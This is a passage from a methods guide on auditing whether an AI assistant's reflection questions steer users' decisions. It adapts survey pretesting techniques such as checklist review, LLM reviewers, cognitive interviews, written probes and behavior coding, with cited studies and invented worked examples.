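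A strict review also flags almost every question. Willis and Lessler expect new users to complain that every question has something wrong with it. They reply that no survey question is perfect and that some faults matter much more than others. They suggest using the flags to decide what to look into when testing the question on people, and this is also the best way to use them for the assistant's questions.

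### Which steps carry over

Willis and Lessler wrote QAS-99 for questions that an interviewer reads over the telephone to collect information. A reflection question has a different purpose, so some of the 27 decisions don't apply to it and others have to be reinterpreted.

| Step | Decisions | Use for reflection questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reading | 3 | Drop, except for voice assistants |
| 2. Instructions | 2 | Keep, and apply to everything the assistant writes before the question |
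| 3. Clarity | 4 | Keep, but allow some vagueness |
| 4. Assumptions | 3 | Keep |
| 5. Knowledge and memory | 4 | Mostly drop |
| 6. Sensitivity and bias | 3 | Keep |
| 7. Response categories | 7 | Keep only for questions that list options |
| 8. Other problems | 1 | Use for the order of questions |

Step 2 covers introductions and explanations. For an assistant, the equivalent is the text around the question. The reviewer should read the whole message, because "You sound exhausted. What would staying another year cost you?" steers the user more than the question alone.

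Step 3 covers vagueness, which is a serious fault in a survey because the researcher can't compare answers from people who understood the question differently. In a reflection question, vagueness can be an advantage, because each user may read a word like "cost" as whatever matters to her. The reviewer should flag a vague question only if users might not know what to think about, or if one possible reading sounds like advice.

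In Step 4, reviewers look for things the question takes for granted. One of the manual's examples asks how often people choose low-salt foods at the grocery store, which assumes that they go to the grocery store. An assistant makes the same mistake if it asks "How does your partner feel about it?" when the user never mentioned a partner. Reviewers also flag any question that contains two questions, which would include the balanced wording from the previous section. The usual remedy is to ask the two questions separately, but that would bring back the problem of question order. Reviewers can skip this flag for questions that pair two sides on purpose.

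Reviewers who applied most of step 5 would flag nearly every reflection question. Under that step, a question is faulty if it is hypothetical, because people often can't judge what would happen, or if people may not have formed an opinion on the topic. But reflection questions are meant to help users form opinions. There is still reason to flag a question like "So what have you decided?", which can push a user into naming a position before she has one.

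Step 6 includes the most important check for reflection questions, which is whether the wording implies that one answer is more acceptable than the others. The manual's example is "Do you agree that cigarette smoking can cause cancer?" An assistant might ask, "What's really keeping you there?" This appears to ask for reasons to stay, and the auditor may well have grouped it that way, but "really" suggests that the reasons are excuses.

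Step 7 treats an open-ended question as a fault if people will have trouble answering it without guidance. Most reflection questions are open on purpose, so the step is useful only when the assistant lists options. The part worth keeping is the check for missing options. In the manual's example, a question asks people whether they are overweight, underweight or about average. A professional football lineman may be none of these, since his weight is right for his job but far from average. "Are you leaning toward staying or leaving?" has the same fault, because it leaves out any third option.

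Reviewers using QAS-99 assess one question at a time, although the manual warns that earlier questions may affect later ones. A later version, QAS-04, added a step for problems between questions. Schaad and colleagues then turned this step into a separate review of the whole questionnaire, which includes checking whether one question might influence the answer to the next. An auditor can check an assistant's questions for this influence by reading complete conversations and noting which side the assistant asks about first.

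### Three added items

An auditor can add items to the checklist, as Schaad and colleagues did. The three below adapt it to reflection questions. They are not part of QAS-99, and their value is unproven.

- Presupposes an answer: the question takes for granted something that the user hasn't said. To check, the reviewer inserts "if anything" and sees whether the meaning changes. Wording A fails this check.
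- Raises only one side: the question asks for considerations that favor one option. To check, the reviewer writes the mirrored wording and looks at how often the assistant asked that instead, and of whom.
- Offers a closed list: the question names some options and leaves no room for others. To check, the reviewer thinks of a reasonable option that a user in this situation might prefer and sees whether the question allows it.

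These items overlap with the decisions about assumptions, acceptable answers and missing options. The overlap does little harm in a checklist meant to catch as many faults as possible, and separate items let the auditor count these three faults across the whole sample.

### Using language models as reviewers

In *Survey question evaluation at scale* (Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues, 2026), experts took about 15 minutes per question to apply QAS-99, while a language model took less than a minute. At the experts' pace, one person would need about 25 hours to review a hundred wordings.

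Roberts and colleagues tested how well GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reviews survey questions. They used 118 draft questions that master's students had written for a paper questionnaire and had already reviewed with QAS-99. An expert with over 20 years' experience and GPT-4 each reviewed all 118. GPT-4's prompt set out the 27 decisions but gave no examples of faulty questions. GPT-4 flagged an average of 3.5 problems per question, the students 6.3 and the expert 12.1.

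GPT-4 was weakest at some of the checks that matter most for reflection questions. It flagged 24 percent of the problems that the expert had marked as likely to bias answers, while the students flagged 51 percent. This category covers sensitive content and wording, hard demands on memory or arithmetic, and questions that imply a socially acceptable answer. GPT-4 was especially likely to overlook loaded wording and implied answers, and it failed to flag many questions that left out answer options. It did better with long or complicated sentences, which are easier to spot from the text alone.

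The expert was not necessarily right every time the model disagreed. On a subset of 30 questions, the same expert flagged 11.3 problems per question and two other experts flagged 10.6 and 7.3, so part of the gap comes from how strict a reviewer is. Roberts and colleagues therefore do not treat the expert's review as the correct answer.

A newer model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, did much better when given the same prompt and the same 30 questions in May 2026. It caught 62 percent of the bias problems that the expert had flagged, compared with 21 percent for GPT-4, 42 percent for the novices and 67 percent for the experts on average. It also raised more problems that the expert had not. Thirty questions is a small sample, but the difference is large enough that an auditor shouldn't assume a newer model has the same blind spots as an older one, or that it has none.

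Another way to test a reviewer is to give it questions with known faults. Sturgis, Roberts and Robinson (2026), in *LLMs for survey pretesting*, used 20 questions with deliberate faults and, as controls, seven questions from the European Social Survey, a long-running academic survey. They compared a simple prompt for an expert review with three versions of simulated cognitive testing, in which the model imitates a cognitive interview. The best setup, one of the simulated interviews, caught 75 percent of the faults and raised few false alarms, though seven controls give only a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. Reviewing 20 questions took under an hour and cost a few dollars.

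The simulated interviews and the expert review found different kinds of faults, so it makes sense to run both. A simulated interview only predicts how people might misread a question, so the auditor should treat its output as another set of flags.

An auditor could use planted faults to test a model before relying on it. The auditor would start with reflection questions that several people consider fair, add a presupposition to some, remove one side from others, and leave the rest alone. The auditor would then count how many altered and unaltered questions the model flags. This test is worth repeating for each model and prompt, because results on one are a poor guide to another.

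### How the prompt changes the review

The reviewing model's performance depends on how its prompt is written. Sturgis and colleagues found that structured prompts worked well with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but badly with the proprietary model they tested. The open-weight models also caught more of the planted faults but were much worse at telling faulty questions from sound ones.

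Olivos and Liu (2024), in *ChatGPTest*, showed the same sensitivity on a small scale. They gave GPT-4 a student's question about how often people spend time in parks and gardens, with the answers "never", "1-2 days a week" and "3-4 days a week". Under every prompt, GPT-4 pointed out that the answers did not cover everyone. When the prompt also mentioned the aim of the study, GPT-4 stopped commenting on the vague word "activities" and wrongly reported that the answers overlapped.

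In Metheney and Yehle's experiment, telling the model to act as a linguist made it comment more on sentence structure, while telling it to act as a survey expert made it comment more on answer options and on questions that asked two things at once. They ran the experiment in late 2023 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the particular differences are out of date, but it still has practical lessons for anyone prompting a model to review questions.

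Their prompt asked for up to five features of each question that might lead people to interpret it differently. The last comments on the list were the most likely to be off topic, perhaps because the model was filling all five places. In about 15 percent of decisions only the model found a fault, and in about 5 percent only the human expert did. Roberts and colleagues asked for a yes or no on each item and got the opposite pattern, with a model that flagged too few problems. Their expert was also very strict, so the prompts may not account for the whole difference, but an auditor's prompt should at least state that "no problem" is an acceptable answer.

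Some of the false alarms came from missing context. The model flagged a question about not having a passport for assuming that everyone lacked one, because it wasn't given the earlier question that had filtered out passport holders. Reflection questions depend even more on what came before. "What would you miss about your team?" assumes that the user would miss something, unless she has just said that she loves her colleagues. The model and human reviewers should therefore get the whole conversation up to the question.

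Roberts and colleagues improved GPT-4's performance on some checklist items by rewording them as direct questions that spelled out what to look for. They also warn against relying on one prompt and one run. They describe a test in which Tao and colleagues (2024) reduced false flags from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro by combining several runs. An auditor can also combine several runs, and have a person read every question that any run flagged and a random sample of the rest. It also seems wise to review the questions with a different model from the one that wrote them, because a model may miss the same problems in review that it missed when writing.

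### The shortlist

The auditor now has a count and a set of flags for each wording. Part of the list for the job example might look like this, again with invented counts.

| Wording | Times in sample | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| "What would staying another year cost you?" | 46 | Presupposes a cost; one side only |
| "What's really keeping you there?" | 23 | Implies an acceptable answer; presupposes that something is holding her back |
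| "What does a good week at work look like for you?" | 21 | None |
| "Are you leaning toward staying or leaving?" | 19 | Closed list |
| "What would leaving now cost you?" | 17 | Presupposes a cost; one side only |
| "What would you lose by staying another year, and what would you lose by leaving now?" | 15 | Presupposes losses; closed list; two questions in one |

The balanced question has the most flags, although many people would consider it the fairest of the six, so adding up flags is a poor way to rank wordings. A better way is to choose the wordings that the assistant uses most often, then add any rarer ones with a flag that seems serious, such as "What's really keeping you there?" Each one-sided wording should be listed with its mirror image, which the auditor may have to write if the assistant never asked it. The list should also include one or two wordings without flags, so that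 the auditor can find out whether flagged questions do more than unflagged ones. The auditor is choosing the wordings that would do the most harm if they shifted conclusions, whereas survey designers choose partly by how well a question separates one group of people from another, as *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) describes.

A checklist can't show whether any of these wordings shifts users' conclusions. Willis and Lessler say that reviewers have only their own experience and judgment to go on until somebody tests the question. Reviewers can overlook wordings that matter. In the experiments with Polish participants, "forbid" moved people further than "allow", and a reviewer with QAS-99 would have little reason to flag either verb. Reviewers may also flag wordings that have no effect. A user asked what staying another year would cost her may reply "Not much,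 really" and carry on thinking about the pension.

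## Cognitive interviews with users

In a cognitive interview, the auditor watches a user answer a question from the assistant, such as "What's really keeping you there?", and then finds out how the user understood it. A reviewer with a checklist can only guess how users will interpret the question.

In a survey pretest, one person can go through dozens of questions in an hour. Interviews about reflection questions cover fewer, because each person has one decision to think about. Once someone has answered wording A ("What would staying another year cost you?"), their answer to wording B ("What would leaving now cost you?") will partly reflect what A made them think of. Each person can therefore test only one wording, so the auditor has to save the interviews for the most worrying wordings on the shortlist.

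### Finding people with a real decision

Survey researchers recruit for these interviews through advertisements, flyers and support groups rather than by random sampling. In the widely used how-to guide *Cognitive Interviewing*, Willis (1999) advises looking for people to whom the questions apply, with a spread of ages, genders and incomes. For the job example, that means people who have seriously thought about resigning in the past few weeks. Someone who only pretends to be in that position has no pension or colleagues to think about. The auditor needs some people who lean toward leaving, some toward staying and some undecided, since the same wording can push these groups in opposite directions.

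Volunteers tend to be better educated than the public. Willis doesn't consider this a serious flaw, because a question that confuses able volunteers will almost certainly confuse other people too. His argument is good for confusing questions but weaker for leading ones, because an educated volunteer may see through a hint that other users would follow. The auditor should try to recruit people with less schooling and people who are new to AI assistants.

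Participants will discuss a real, private decision, so before they agree to take part, the auditor has to tell them that the session will be recorded, what the recording is for, and who will have access to it.

### One interview from start to finish

The interview begins with a practice task, because few people are used to thinking aloud. In Willis's version, the participant pictures her home and says what she sees and thinks as she counts the windows. If she says only "eleven", the interviewer gives her another practice task.

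The interviewer then gives the think-aloud instruction, which could be: "Please say whatever goes through your mind as you read and type. You don't need to explain it or put it in order." The second sentence is included because explaining a thought can change it. Willis also recommends telling people that the interviewer didn't write the questions, so that they feel free to criticize. But if the interviewer mentions that the assistant's questions may be biased, the person will look for a bias she would otherwise have missed. It is enough to say that the interviewer is testing an assistant and didn't build it.

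The person then rates how likely she is to leave her job, from 0 to 100, and starts the chat. A developer can set up a test version of the assistant that answers her first message with wording A verbatim and then carries on as usual. An outside auditor can use the public app and study whichever question the assistant asks, or build an imperfect copy of the assistant on the same model.

During the chat, the interviewer says almost nothing, except to ask what the participant is thinking if she goes quiet. Experienced survey interviewers can find this difficult. Willis warns that they have learned to reword a faulty question for a confused respondent, whereas here the interviewer wants to see the confusion. If the participant asks, "Does it mean money?", the interviewer can ask what she would take it to mean if she were alone.

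When the chat is over, she gives the rating again, and this second rating is her conclusion. The interviewer asks probes about how she understood the question only after this rating, and can then ask for the rating a third time. If the third rating differs from the second, the probes may have changed it, which gives a rough idea of how much the interview itself can affect her rating. Finally, the interviewer shows her wording B and gives her time to think about it, so that she doesn't go home having considered only one side of a decision she really has to make.

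The interview should take about an hour. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong, in their guidelines on cognitive interviews for multi-country surveys, limit interviews to 90 minutes and advise against doing more than three a day. Willis estimates that each interview takes at least three hours of work, including preparation and the write-up.

### Thinking aloud or answering probes

The interviewer says so little during a think-aloud that she is unlikely to put ideas into the person's head. The person may also bring up something the interviewer would never have asked about. In Willis's example, a man asked how often he talked to a doctor in the past year wonders aloud whether to count a neighbor who is a doctor, his children's pediatrician, and a chiropractor. But many people aren't good at thinking aloud, even after practice. They answer the question and stop, or wander off the subject.

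Verbal probes are easier for the person than thinking aloud, and they let the interviewer go straight to a suspected problem, but a probe can suggest its own answer. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong describe the Three-Step Test Interview, which combines the two methods for questionnaires that people fill in by themselves. The person first thinks aloud while filling in the form. The interviewer then asks about gaps in what the person said and did, and finally about their experiences and opinions. This suits a chat with an assistant, where the person also reads and answers on their own.

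The auditor also has to choose when to probe. Survey interviewers mostly probe right after each answer. Willis warns that a person probed only at the end may have forgotten what she was thinking and may make up an explanation.

For reflection questions, the auditor should still wait until the chat ends. "What came to mind first?" is itself a question that helps a person think something through. If the interviewer asks it during the chat, the auditor is testing wording A together with a second reflection question that no ordinary user would get. Waiting does little harm if the chat lasts only ten minutes, and the interviewer can help the person remember by scrolling back to the assistant's question.

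A screen recording helps the interviewer decide what to ask about. In *Verbal Reports Are Data!*, Conrad, Blair and Tracy recommend probing only when something in the person's behavior suggests a problem, such as a long silence, a lot of "um", or a changed answer. In these conditional probes, the interviewer describes the behavior and asks about it, for example by mentioning that the person took a little while to answer and asking what they were thinking. In a chat, the equivalent signs are a long pause before typing, a half-written reply that the person deletes, or a reply to a different question from the one the assistant asked. The interviewer can note the moment and wait until the person's conclusion is on record before saying, "You wrote something here and then deleted it. What was it?"

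### A probe script for wording A

The wording of the probes matters as much as the wording of the assistant's question. In *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of probe wording during the pretest of a Chicago health survey, where most participants were Latino. They randomly assigned people to leading or open probes and analyzed 67 of the interviews. One survey question was about how important it is that people are judged by their own actions and not their families'. With the leading probe, interviewers asked whether the respondent had thought primarily about the judgments of strangers, and with the open probe they asked who the respondent had pictured doing the judging.

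The researchers deliberately built unlikely readings into the leading probes, but people still accepted the suggested reading, wholly or partly, 45 percent of the time. People who got the open probes named the same reading 23 percent of the time, usually along with others. It was the only reading given in 39 percent of answers to leading probes, compared with 10 percent for open probes. With leading probes, people without a bachelor's degree accepted the suggestion 53 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for graduates.

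If an interviewer asks "Did you feel the assistant was telling you to leave?", many people will therefore probably say yes, whatever they felt. The script below uses open probes, with fallbacks for people who get stuck. The fallbacks list several possibilities, as Willis recommends, so that no single one stands out.

| Probe | If the person is stuck | What the answer can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "In your own words, what was the assistant asking you?" | "What did 'cost' mean to you there?" | Whether she thought of money, health, time or something else, and whether she heard advice |
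| "What was the first thing that came to mind when you read it?" | "Was it about your present job, about leaving, or about something else?" | What the wording reminded her of |
| "What answer, if any, did you think you were supposed to give?" | "A big cost, a small cost, no cost, or whatever was true for you?" | Whether the wording seemed to favor one answer |
| "What, if anything, did you think about but leave out of your reply?" | Scroll back to her reply and let her read it | Thoughts that the chat log doesn't contain |
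| "What, if anything, matters to this decision but never came up in the chat?" | Accept "nothing" and move on | What the wording may have crowded out |

The first four probes are about what happened during the chat. The last one prompts her to think of something new, so it has to come after the others, and her answer isn't evidence of what was on her mind earlier. The interviewers use the same script for wording B. If people who got A say that the pension never came up, and people who got B say the same about the missed raise, the auditor has a good idea of what each wording leaves out.

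An auditor who has already used a language model to simulate interviews can write extra probes about the problems the model predicted, as long as the probes are open-ended.

### What a finding looks like

Willis suggests that interviewers write their comments under the question they tested. In his example, the question is how far people routinely travel to get health care, but the answer choices are amounts of time. All four people he describes had trouble with it. Three objected that the answer depends on which doctor they are going to see, and the fourth replied, "five miles". In the comment, he also says that the designers haven't decided what they want to know. Pointing this out is more useful than quickly rewording the question.

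Here is an invented finding for wording A, written in the same way:

We tested the question "What would staying another year cost you?" in five interviews, with three people leaning toward leaving and two toward staying. Three people took "cost" to mean money and worked out a lost raise or bonus. One of them said in the probes that she wanted to leave because she was bored, which never came up in the chat. Two people thought they were supposed to name a large cost. One of them, who leaned toward staying, said, "I figured it had spotted something I hadn't," and his rating rose from 30 to 45, though we can't tell whether the question caused that. If we don't want people to think about money first, "cost" is the wrong word, and in round 2 we could ask, "What, if anything, would you lose by staying another year?"

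The note describes the five people, separates their words from the interviewer's interpretation, and doesn't claim that the question changed anyone's conclusion. "Two out of five" doesn't mean that 40 percent of users will hear a hint. Willis warns against treating laboratory percentages as forecasts, because the sample is small and isn't random.

Interviewers then compare notes, the developer revises the question, and new people test the revision. Willis advises stopping after as few as four interviews if a serious fault is already obvious, since further interviews would add little. Survey researchers usually manage up to three or four rounds. If the model writes its own questions, the developer revises the instruction instead, then collects a fresh sample of questions before the next round, because the model may not follow the new instruction. An outside auditor can't revise anything and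 only reports the findings.

The revision in the example adds "if anything", and there is some evidence that changes of this kind matter. Willis describes a survey question about how much time people spent at work on strenuous activities such as lifting. When interviewers asked people who had answered one to four hours about their working day, many turned out to be office workers who did little or no heavy work. They seem to have been embarrassed to answer "none". The designers revised the question to ask first whether the job involved such work at all. Willis and a colleague, Susan Schechter, predicted that a version with this first step would produce lower figures, and it did in field studies of 78 to almost 1,000 people. They made similar predictions for four other questions, and of the five predictions, four proved right and one partly right. Wording A has a similar fault, because a user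 who can't think of any cost may feel that she ought to find one.

Sometimes it is better to drop a question than to reword it. Willis's team tested a question asking people for the primary reason they had not tested their homes for radon, a radioactive gas. Most had no particular reason, but instead of saying that they had never thought about it, they tried to come up with something more respectable. The team recommended deleting the question. Similarly, if an assistant asks someone who has stayed in a job out of habit "What's really keeping you there?", she might make up a reason and then use it to decide whether to stay or go.

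### How many interviews

Suppose a question causes a certain problem for a share $p$ of users, for example by sounding like advice to resign. If the interviews are independent and always reveal the problem when it occurs, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ interviews follows from the same reasoning as for the assistant's replies:

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

A problem that affects 10 percent of users has a 41 percent chance of turning up in 5 interviews and a 79 percent chance in 15. If 15 interviews reveal no problems, the auditor can be 95 percent confident only that any given problem affects fewer than about 18 percent of users.

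Interviewers also miss problems that do occur. Blair and Conrad (2011), in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, add the chance $d$ that an interview reveals the problem when the person has it:

$$P = 1-(1-dp)^n$$

If interviews catch the problem half the time, the two chances above fall to 23 and 54 percent. Blair and Conrad calculate that a 95 percent chance of seeing a problem that affects 5 percent of people requires 65 interviews if $d$ is 0.9 and 148 if $d$ is 0.4. These figures are illustrations, because nobody can measure $d$ and $p$ separately, but they suggest that the usual round of 5 to 15 interviews is good only for finding common problems.

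Blair and Conrad also tested this on real interviews. They took 60 questions from established surveys and damaged each one to cause trouble for at least some people. Ten interviewers, who didn't know what the faults were, did nine interviews each. The 90 interviews revealed 210 different problems. The researchers drew repeated random samples from the 90 to work out what a smaller study would have found.

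| Interviews | Share of the 210 problems found, on average |
|---|---|
| 5 | 22 percent |
| 10 | About a third |
| 15 | 45 percent |
| 20 | Half |
| 50 | 80 percent |

Small samples were better at finding the problems that experts rated as most damaging, but even with 25 interviews, about a fifth of those problems had less than a 50% chance of being found. The study had no independent check on whether every problem was genuine. If some were false alarms, a larger sample would have collected more of them, and the table would overstate the benefit of the extra interviews.

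Willis argues that small samples are acceptable because cognitive interviews aren't meant for estimating percentages, and a single interview can be enough to establish that a question doesn't work for people in some situation. Blair and Conrad agree that one interview may be enough, but nobody knows in advance whether the interview that reveals the problem will be the fifth or the fiftieth.

The number of interviews an audit needs depends on their purpose. A few are enough to discover a common reading, such as taking "cost" to mean money, but they are poor evidence that a wording is harmless. Revising the wording between rounds also affects the count. Three rounds of five interviews give a problem 15 chances to appear only if the revisions leave it unchanged. If the last revision introduces a problem that affects 10 percent of users, only five people have tested it, and the chance of seeing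 it is 41 percent.

At three hours each, 15 interviews on each of the six shortlisted wordings would take 270 hours. Five on each would take 90 hours, and most audits will have to settle for about that many and look for rarer problems with other methods.

### Problems that aren't there

Interviewers also report problems that interviewees never had. In *Aspects of data quality in cognitive interviews*, Conrad and Blair examined how well analysts agree on what they hear. Eight interviewers did five interviews each with a 49-question survey, and four other people listened to the recordings and judged whether the interviewee had a problem with each question.

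The interviewers and the listeners often disagreed. Their agreement averaged 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The listeners found 0.42 problems per question when a problem counted if at least one of the four noticed it. When at least two had to notice it, they found 0.09, almost 80 percent fewer.

Half of the interviewers were experienced and worked as they usually did, while the other half were less experienced and had learned to use only conditional probes. The experienced group reported one and a half times as many problems, but agreement with the listeners was lower for their interviews (0.24) than for the other group's (0.38). The groups differed in experience as well as method, so the probes may not explain all of these differences.

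In the transcripts, one of the conditional interviewers noticed a pause after a question about who should pay for transporting radioactive waste. The respondent then explained that he or she wasn't sure who was producing the waste, which is a clear fault in the question. After a question about the police and domestic violence, an experienced interviewer asked what several terms meant, including "just a family matter", although the respondent had shown no sign of confusion about them. A hesitant answer to such a probe may only mean that the terms are hard to define. More than a third of the experienced group's probes were about words that respondents had shown no sign of misunderstanding.

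In a 2009 study that Conrad summarizes on his page *Cognitive Interviewing*, the same two researchers found that interviewers who probed beyond what people had reported tended to see problems where most judges saw none. The judges still largely agreed about which questions most needed repair. An auditor can therefore rely more on the interviews' ranking of the wordings than on any single remark.

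The script above puts all five probes to every user, so it goes beyond what people report unprompted and may turn up problems they didn't experience. The risk is worth taking because a user who follows a hint without noticing it will show no sign of trouble. The auditor can reduce the risk by having two people read each transcript separately and by marking whether the user raised each problem herself or only after a probe. A problem that only one reader sees is still worth testing in an experiment, but the report shouldn't present it as something users experienced.

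### What people can't report, and what reporting changes

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people can't directly observe their own higher mental processes, such as how they reach a judgment. Conrad, Blair and Tracy give a political example from work by Wilson and two colleagues. Experiments had shown that voters' preferences depended largely on how often they had come across a candidate and which party their parents supported. Most voters are probably unaware of this, and when asked why they like the candidate, they will give other reasons that come to mind.

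A user who got wording A is in the same position. If it reminded her of the tedious meetings, she will honestly say that they were the reason for her conclusion. She can't know that wording B would have reminded her of her colleagues. Only a comparison with people who got another wording can show whether the question shifts conclusions. The absence of a report also proves little. A user who replies at once that she's happy where she is may simply be recalling a settled view, with no train of thought to describe.

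Thinking aloud is itself a form of reflection, so it may change the conclusion the auditor is studying. Herbert Simon, whose think-aloud technique survey researchers borrowed, and Anders Ericsson reviewed many studies of this effect. They concluded that people who think aloud may take longer but do equally well on mainly verbal tasks, as long as they report only what is currently on their minds and don't explain or evaluate it.

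Other experiments have found that thinking aloud changed performance. In one, it made people worse at mental arithmetic and better at a gambling task. Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes*, found that it raised older adults' scores on Raven's Matrices, a test of reasoning with visual patterns.

Wilson and Schooler's (1991) experiment on strawberry jam should worry an auditor most. They had people rate several brands, and half of the people first wrote down the reasons for their preferences. Those who gave no reasons agreed closely with experts, while those who wrote down their reasons hardly agreed with them. One explanation is that having to give reasons leads people to look for the option that is easiest to justify, which may not be the one they like best. A user who has to justify staying in her job may find it much easier to describe her low salary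 than how much she likes being there.

The jam experiment doesn't contradict Ericsson and Simon, because its participants explained themselves, which the two had ruled out. For the audit, a user would need to keep to reporting her thoughts while she answers wording A, and that seems doubtful because wording A asks her for reasons. She might have typed "my sanity" and moved on if she were alone, but may give three well-argued answers with an interviewer listening. Ericsson and Simon were also asking whether people do a task equally well. A job decision has no correct answer to score, so thinking aloud could leave a user's reasoning as good as ever and still lead her to a different conclusion.

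Cibelli Hibben and de Jong caution that people in a laboratory are likely to think harder about questions than real respondents do. This could distort an audit in either direction. A user who thinks harder may notice that wording A is one-sided and correct for it, making the question look safer than it is. Or she may think of more drawbacks than she would have at home, making the question look worse.

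The jam result may also apply to reflection questions, since many of them ask people for reasons. If wordings A and B both shift users' conclusions, the cause may be having to give reasons, whatever the wording. The comparison with users who got no question is meant to detect this.

There are several ways to keep the interviews from spoiling the rest of the audit:

- The interviewer records the conclusion before asking any probes.
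- Nobody who takes part in an interview takes part in the experiment, and the interviewees' ratings don't count toward any estimate of the shift.
- Some interviewees chat in silence and describe their thoughts afterwards, while watching the screen recording. If the people who think aloud give much longer or more balanced replies to the assistant, the auditor knows that the method is affecting them.

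The third measure takes no extra work and is a reason not to have everyone think aloud. But with five or ten people in each group, only a very large difference would be noticeable.

### Written probes in online surveys

The auditor can also put probes in writing, as open questions at the end of an online study. The user chats with the assistant, gives her rating, and then answers a question such as "In your own words, what was the assistant asking you?" in a text box. Survey researchers call this web probing or online probing. Everyone gets the same probe, users have no interviewer they might try to impress, and hundreds of people can answer within a day or two. The method misses people who aren't online, but that hardly matters for an assistant that is itself online.

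Written probes get less detailed answers than interviews. Some people leave the box empty or type "not sure", and nobody is there to ask what they mean. A larger sample can make up for this. Suppose a question sounds like advice to resign to 2 percent of users, and an interview with one of them would reveal this 80 percent of the time but a written probe only 40 percent. By Blair and Conrad's formula, 15 interviews have a 21 percent chance of finding the problem, and 200 written answers have an 80 percent chance. Interviews are still better for finding out why the question sounds like advice, so it makes sense to do them first and then use written probes to find out how common each reading is.

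With enough answers, the auditor can compare wordings. In an invented example, 60 of 200 people who got wording A write that they were supposed to name a large downside of staying, and 20 of 200 who got wording B write the same about leaving. That would mean users hear a stronger hint in A, but it would show only how they understood the question. The coders who sort the answers shouldn't know which wording each person got, so the auditor has to remove any words in the answers that reveal it.

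Written probes can affect people just as spoken ones can. Two or three are enough, and they should go on a separate page after the last rating, so that users can't go back and change their ratings. If the auditor plans to ask for the rating again some weeks later, the probes could affect that answer by prompting users to think further about the decision. The simplest precaution is to give the probes to a randomly chosen half of the users. The other half's later ratings will then be unaffected by the probes, and comparing the two halves will show whether the probes changed the later ratings.

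## Coding behavior in conversation transcripts

Behavior coding relies on what users did when the assistant asked a question, whereas interviews and written probes rely on what people say about the question afterwards. Coders read conversations and mark, for example, every user who asked what a question meant. These can be ordinary conversations with no interviewer present, and an auditor can code hundreds of them.

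### How survey researchers code an interview

Coders compare each exchange with an ideal one. In the ideal Fowler describes in *Using Behavior Coding to Evaluate Survey Questions*, the interviewer reads the question exactly as worded, and the respondent understands it as intended, retrieves the information and answers in the required form. Fowler lists three premises behind the method: departures from the ideal may point to problems that threaten the data, the wording of the question is often the direct cause, and people's behavior often reveals the problem. The second premise came from studies of interviewer training, in which certain questions kept causing problems however much training the interviewers had.

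Cannell, Oksenberg and colleagues (1989), in *New Techniques for Pretesting Survey Questions*, turned behavior coding into a pretest. Six interviewers telephoned 60 people, asked them 60 questions from existing health surveys, and recorded the calls with permission. Coders marked whether the interviewer read each question exactly, with a slight change, or with a change of meaning. They also marked respondents who interrupted with an answer, asked for clarification, sounded unsure of their answer, gave an unusable answer, said "don't know" or refused. They counted a behavior only once each time a question was asked, because repeats were rare and added little.

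The researchers then calculated how often each behavior occurred and examined any question for which at least one behavior reached 15 percent of askings. By that standard, 36 of the 60 questions drew too many unusable answers and 15 drew too many requests for clarification. Sometimes the behavior code was enough to identify the problem. People interrupted a question about the cost of their last doctor's visit because it continued after the question mark with an explanation of what to leave out. When asked for the date of their last general checkup, 87 percent gave an unusable answer because the question didn't say that the form required a month and year. For 33 reworded questions, the average rate of unusable answers fell from 37 to 20 percent in a second round of interviews.

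The 15 percent line is a convention. If a question is asked 60 times and its true rate is 15 percent, the observed rate will usually fall between 6 and 24 percent, so the line is best used to decide which questions to examine first.

### Whether the codes track data quality

For decades, researchers mostly assumed that a question people answer smoothly also produces good data. Hess and Singer tested this in *Predicting Test-Retest Reliability from Behavior Coding*, using a 1995 US survey about whether households had enough food. Coders analyzed 136 recorded interviews, and the Census Bureau separately asked 1,162 people the same questions again, usually within a week. A question is unreliable if many people change their answer that quickly. Hess and Singer measured this with an index that is 0 if nobody changes their answer and 100 if the two answers match no better than chance.

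Across the 37 questions that could be compared, the index was about 6 points lower, meaning higher reliability, for every 10-point increase in the percentage of respondents who gave a usable answer. How accurately interviewers read a question did not predict its reliability, probably because they read almost all questions correctly. Together, the two codes explained 20 percent of the variation in reliability across questions.

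The link held only for questions about food spending and about programs such as food stamps, which asked for facts from the past week or month. Questions about running short of food, most of which covered the past year, mostly went smoothly, but people answered them inconsistently. Questions about worrying over food were unreliable regardless of their codes. A reflection question is closer to these than to a question about last week's groceries, so smooth replies to wording A ("What would staying another year cost you?") are weak evidence that it is harmless. Hess and Singer also urge caution about their result because most of the coded interviews came from low-income households and the two sets of interviews involved different people.

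There is better evidence that the codes measure something about the question. Fowler reports that when two interviewing staffs used the same questionnaire, the rates of each behavior per question correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 between the staffs. Johnson, Shariff-Marco and colleagues (2015), in *Sources of Interactional Problems in a Survey of Racial/Ethnic Discrimination*, analyzed 13,999 exchanges and found that problems depended on features of the question such as its answer format. But older respondents had more trouble on every code, so an auditor who compares two wordings should check that similar users got each one.

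### A code table for chat logs

In a text chat, users can't interrupt, and the log doesn't record tone of voice, but the transcript already exists. *Methods of Behavior Coding of Survey Interviews*, Ongena and Dijkstra's review of 48 coding schemes, reports that coding from transcripts could take six times as long as the interview, partly because someone had to type it up.

The survey codes also identify obstacles to a usable answer, while the auditor of an assistant looks for signs of steering. The table below adapts the codes for that purpose. It is not an established scheme, and its link to shifts in users' conclusions is untested.

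| Side | Code | When to assign it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Departs from the instructed wording | It asks something other than what its instructions call for | Told to ask about both options, it asks only wording A |
| Assistant | Presupposes an answer | The question takes for granted something the user hasn't said | "What's really keeping you there?" |
| Assistant | Asks two things at once | The message contains two questions that could have different answers | "What would you miss, and does your manager know?" |
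| Assistant | Follows up on one side only | The user mentions both options and it pursues one | She mentions boredom and her pension, and it asks about the boredom |
| User | Asks what is meant | She asks for an explanation of the question | "Cost in what sense?" |
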